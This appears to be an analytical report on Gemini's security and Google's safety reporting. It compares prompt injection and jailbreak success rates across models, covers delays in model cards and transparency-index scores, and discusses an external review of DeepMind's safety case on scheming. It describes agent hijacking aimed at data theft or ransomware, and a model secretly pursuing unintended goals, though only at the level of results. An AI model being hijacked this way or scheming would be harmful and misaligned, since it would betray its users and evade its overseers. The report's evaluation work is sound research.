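Gemini still trailed its best rivals in the first half of 2026. On LivePI, another prompt injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a benchmark-tracking page dated May 2026. Gemini's rate was the highest of five models, but two others were within three points of it. Wizwand gives no margins of error or numbers of attempts, so Gemini's last place means little, but its gap with Claude is harder to dismiss.

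Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly on jailbreaks. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

With Gemini 4, Google appears to have overtaken its rivals in resisting prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real ones the company has seen. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. These are some of the results from its ranking of 22 models, including some released in November 2026.

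| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 points |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

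Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is probably not luck, since their margins of error don't overlap. Its lead over Argon could be luck, and so could Argon's lead over GPT-6 Astra. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, and the ranking does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

PromptArmor sells security services, so it gains from showing that even the best models are vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favour Google. Its ranking is therefore better evidence of Gemini 4's security than anything in Google's launch posts. Google's claim in those posts to beat other frontier models was about general ability. The misuse safeguards chapter of Google's Argon safety report has no heading for prompt injection.

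The ranking is less useful for comparing Gemini 4 with its predecessors. It includes only one older Gemini model, the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash, and omits Gemini 3 Pro and the 3.5 family. The large gap between Flash's 22.4% and Carbon's 2.4% means Gemini 4 is very likely an improvement, but part of the gap may be the difference between a Flash model and a leading one.

PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only one it knows of on which any attack has succeeded against Carbon. That is consistent with Google's 0.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it also shows that a model with a zero score on one set of attacks can still be vulnerable to others. All the percentages in the ranking fit a total of 210 runs per model, which would make Carbon's 2.4% five successes. If those were spread over several tasks, an attacker who kept trying could expect a much better than 2.4% chance of eventually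 succeeding. If they all came from the same attack on one task, repeating the other attacks might achieve nothing.

PromptArmor also wrote its test cases in advance, so they don't show what an attacker could do after studying Carbon. Gray Swan's recurring competitions come closer to showing this, because people can adjust their attacks as they go. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest against agents in the software that companies deploy, which tests the model and the product together.

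A lead on prompt injection does not extend to every kind of attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, another model in the family, the rates were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons in November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates were 1.4% and 2.9%.

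## What late and thin reports did to the credibility of the claims

Outside tests suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google had said. But the results came out after the launch, and Google had published no figures of its own. How much people could reasonably trust the claim at the time depended on what Google had published by then.

### Delays from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 4 Carbon

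The table counts each delay from the day the public could first use the model, whatever label Google gave the release.

| Model | Public access | First card | First dangerous-capability results | Delay in days (card / results) | Outside testers named? | Security claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | Still none in late March 2025 | None by mid-April 2025 | Over 100 / over 120 | No card to name them in | Baseline for the May 2025 claim |
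| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 22 / 34 | On 29 August 2025, to TIME | "Most secure model family to date" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 / 0 | Mentioned without names | Covered by the family claim |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 / 0 | Yes, in the launch post | "Most secure model yet" |
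| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, in brief | 0 / 0 | No | Gemini 3 claim repeated that month |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Cyber conclusion only, without scores | None apparent | Unclear | "Frontier safeguards" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 / 0, or up to 13 from the first defender's access | Testing described, names unclear | Skill at cyber defence |
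| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not in Google's index in early November | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0.0% attack success on one prompt injection benchmark |

By the summer of 2025, before Gemini 3, Google was publishing its model cards on time. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out with the model on 1 August and included results for weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. The results were not especially flattering, since Google could not yet say whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for weapons and added safeguards as a precaution. Google had held the model back in May for more safety tests, so this time the release waited for the results. The card came out four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter can't have caused the change, though the criticism that spring might have.

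Google has been less consistent about naming outside testers. It named four groups on the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro, but described no outside testing in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even at the Gemini 3 launch, it gave no test dates or timetable for future reports. Its documents for models released between the major versions also stayed thin.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the first row of the table, also had no card in late March 2025, even though Google had made it generally available in February. This weakens Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no card while it was "experimental".

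### How two indices scored Google

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, with one point available for each of 100 indicators that range from training data to whistleblower protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies. Google was one of seven that filled in their own reports, and it chose Gemini 2.5 as its flagship. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results. One lead author took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

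Google scored 41 out of 100, six points lower than in 2024 and almost exactly the average. The average fell from 58 to 41. Google's lower score does not show that it became more secretive, because the researchers had made the test harder and only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as before.

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), an article about the index, said that Google had been "significantly delayed" in releasing the Gemini 2.5 card and technical report. But the delay doesn't seem to have lowered Google's score. One indicator covers whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results "concurrent with release". According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which gives the reasons for each score, Google lost that point because of missing figures. It had listed ten risks: four from its Frontier Safety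 Framework and six kinds of harmful content. It had published results for the first four but only broad scores for the other six. By that reasoning, Google would have lost the point even if it had published the same material on launch day.

Google lost points in the index for thin reporting. It described its outside testing at some length, and said that it paid the groups and that a "government body" had tested the model. But it lost one point for not naming the testers and another for not saying how many it had contracted. It gave TIME four testers' names that August, while companies were still revising their answers for the index. It also lost the point for showing how well its safety training works, because it had compared new models with old ones instead of the same model before and after the training.

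The index's scoring can also be lenient. Google earned a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, although it had never published the scores that trigger an alert.

The other index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the December 2025 edition. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

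| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |

Google DeepMind's grades in 2026 ranged from a B− for information sharing to a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. The institute gave it a C+ for risk assessment, placing it slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic because its model cards were less detailed. One reviewer also noted that nobody had formally audited its tests.

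None of the 37 indicators measures how soon a company publishes a safety report, so the grades are weak evidence about the delays of 2025. The institute also campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the institute about this will score worse. The evidence ends four months before Google published the Argon report, which would probably have improved Google's grade.

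### Google beside its peers

Google was not unusually late in 2025. OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI then decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", although it advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had identified some risks. OpenAI has since done better, publishing a report with GPT-5, according to TIME, and the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment in 2026.

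Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and Meta never followed it with a technical report. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. By mid-2026 it had run more tests and published a more detailed safety framework, which helped it rise from sixth to fourth in the Safety Index. TIME reported that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4 by late August 2025. Reviewers for the 2026 index had some xAI tests to grade, but one reviewer found "gaping holes", including a lack of data on AI research capabilities, and the company fell to seventh.

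### Why a missing report weakens a claim

"Most secure" is a comparison, and nobody can check a comparison without results for both sides. This objection applies more to Gemini 3 than to Gemini 2.5. When Google called Gemini 2.5 its most secure family in May 2025, it published attack success rates the same day. When it called Gemini 3 its most secure model in November, its safety report was on time but contained no such rates. The late reports and the unsupported security claim therefore belong to different releases. In March 2025, outsiders had to take on trust that Google had tested the model's safety, rather than a claim about its security.

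A review of one of Google's own documents shows what checking can achieve. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own position and surroundings) and the ability to act covertly as well as the best humans.
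2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing the safety case and finding the first step of its argument weak. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth, and a model with access to important systems might do similar damage without being good at hiding.

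Although the reviewers disagreed with Google, they called its safety case unusually explicit compared with what most companies publish and wanted other developers to follow its example. But they could not tell whether Google had used the argument when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research, so here, too, it was hard to connect Google's evidence with its decisions.

Timing matters because most people pay attention to a model, and decide whether to use it, around its launch. In March 2025, reporters could write only that the report was missing. By the time Google disclosed the cyber alert, the public had been using the model for weeks.

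Silence at launch is also evidence, if only weak evidence. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a company has tested its model properly. Suppose also that 90% of companies that have done so publish a report on launch day, compared with 30% of those that have not. After a launch without a report, the reader's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

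These numbers are made up, but they help in judging Google's defence that the model was "experimental". If readers had known that Google never documented experimental models, the lack of documentation would have given them no reason to change their 80% estimate. But Google did not explain the policy until nine days after the release, and the missing card for Gemini 2.0 Flash gave people reason to doubt that the policy was the whole explanation.

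People can easily take "secure" to mean "safe". Google's researchers carefully distinguish the two, but the company's public writing does not. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, repeats the security claim for Gemini 3 and adds, in the same sentence, that no earlier Google model had gone through such thorough safety tests. The wording makes the safety tests sound like the reason for calling the model secure. That is a fair reading of the sentence, so Google can hardly complain if people treat a late safety report as a reason to doubt its security claims.

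### How good are Google's replies?

Google's main reply is that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Nobody has shown otherwise, and this is a decent answer to the charge of recklessness. It does less to make Google's claims credible, because outsiders had only Google's word for the testing, and it is still unclear whether the tests for dangerous capabilities were finished. Google's answers for the transparency index are not much help. It wrote that outside safety testers get access "before the model is generally available". Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available only in June, so that statement could be true even if testers started well after the March release.

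Another reply is that some details would help attackers. In the Deep Think card, Google withheld information on how someone might use the model to build a weapon, which is sensible. In its answers for the index, it also cited security as a reason not to describe its training data or release the code for testing its safeguards. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who knows the training data may find it easier to plant harmful examples in it. Google also openly gave a commercial reason, saying that figures on computing power could help competitors.

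But this reply can't explain a delay. If the cyber results were safe to publish on 28 April, they would have been just as safe on 25 March, assuming Google had them by then. It also doesn't explain why Google left out how often the older model broke its content rules, a figure that would help readers far more than attackers.

Google supported its May 2025 security claim with a detailed paper, but there was no equivalent paper for its November claim. The May paper includes results that make the model look bad, and Google deserves some trust for publishing them. Three months after the November claim, Google wrote that its evaluations had shown "specific gains" in resisting prompt injection, but again gave no numbers. Later outside tests suggest that the gains were real, which makes it odder that Google did not publish its own results.

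The last reply is that reporting has improved, as the table of delays shows. This is a reason to trust the claims Google makes now, but it doesn't improve the record from spring 2025. The improvement also varies by release. Someone who had read only the Argon report would expect more from the Gemini 3.5 Flash card than it provides.

### Who lost confidence in Google?

There is plenty of evidence that the delays hurt Google's standing with experts and legislators. Policy specialists such as Kevin Bankston and Peter Wildeford criticised the company by name within weeks, and sixty parliamentarians accused it of a breach of trust. In December, nearly nine months after the release, the transparency index still cited the Gemini 2.5 delay as an example of declining openness.

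However, these criticisms don't show how far anyone's trust fell. Some of the critics, like PauseAI, were already wary of AI companies. The closest thing to a measure of trust is Google DeepMind's grade in the Safety Index, which rose between July 2025 and July 2026. But it is a poor measure, because the experts were grading a whole range of practices.

The 2026 reviewers' complaint about Google's credibility was about politics. They saw a gap between Demis Hassabis's public warnings about AI and Google's conduct as a company, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to what Google, OpenAI and xAI do. It had made a similar complaint about the whole industry in December 2025, in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

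Governments kept working with Google. The British government agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind within about four months of the letter, and in 2026 government agencies joined the programme that gave defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon. They may have trusted Google's claims or just wanted the models. Government agencies can also ask for private briefings, so a thin public report matters less to them than to a small software company.

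The effect on ordinary users and business customers is harder to establish. Usage figures would not be enough, because people may choose a better or cheaper model even if they distrust its maker. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, criticised the Gemini 3 safety report but still considered making Gemini his main model. A survey of businesses on whether missing safety documents had delayed or prevented a purchase would be more useful. Without such evidence, it is unclear whether Google lost customers because of the criticism.

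### Why the reports became fuller in 2026

Public pressure, new laws and more dangerous models could each explain the length of the Argon report.

Pressure probably had the most effect on when Google published results and whether it named its testers. Google published its first dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro within two weeks of the criticism of the first card, and it named its testers when TIME asked about the parliamentarians' letter. At the next major launch, it named the same groups on the first day. But pressure doesn't explain why the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash were so thin a few months later, unless Google thought people had stopped looking. Wan and colleagues ranked Google and four other large developers in the middle of their index. They suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one, which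 may explain why pressure has limits.

The law explains the Argon report's form better than its length. Google published both of those thin cards after California's act took effect. The Argon report's title echoes the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code requires at most a public summary. Google published the whole report, so it either did more than it had to or found it easier to publish much of what it had already written.

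Model capability best fits the pattern in Google's reporting. Google wrote fuller reports when a model was a big step up or came close to a CCL, as with Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. It wrote short cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, which it judged to be below every CCL. This is partly because Google's framework requires it to justify its safeguards once it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, which gives it much more to report. But the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was thin even though the model had crossed an alert threshold, so capability can't be the whole explanation. My best guess is that capability determined how much Google had to report and outside pressure determined how soon it did so, with the law making both harder to reverse.

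Outsiders now have more information about Google's test results but less assurance that a bad result would stop a release. In 2025 Google told the transparency researchers that its response to a dangerous result "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". A reviewer for the 2026 Safety Index judged that Google had since effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had retreated as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. For Google the change may be smaller than it sounds, because "may involve" was never a firm promise and the company still requires a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a CCL.
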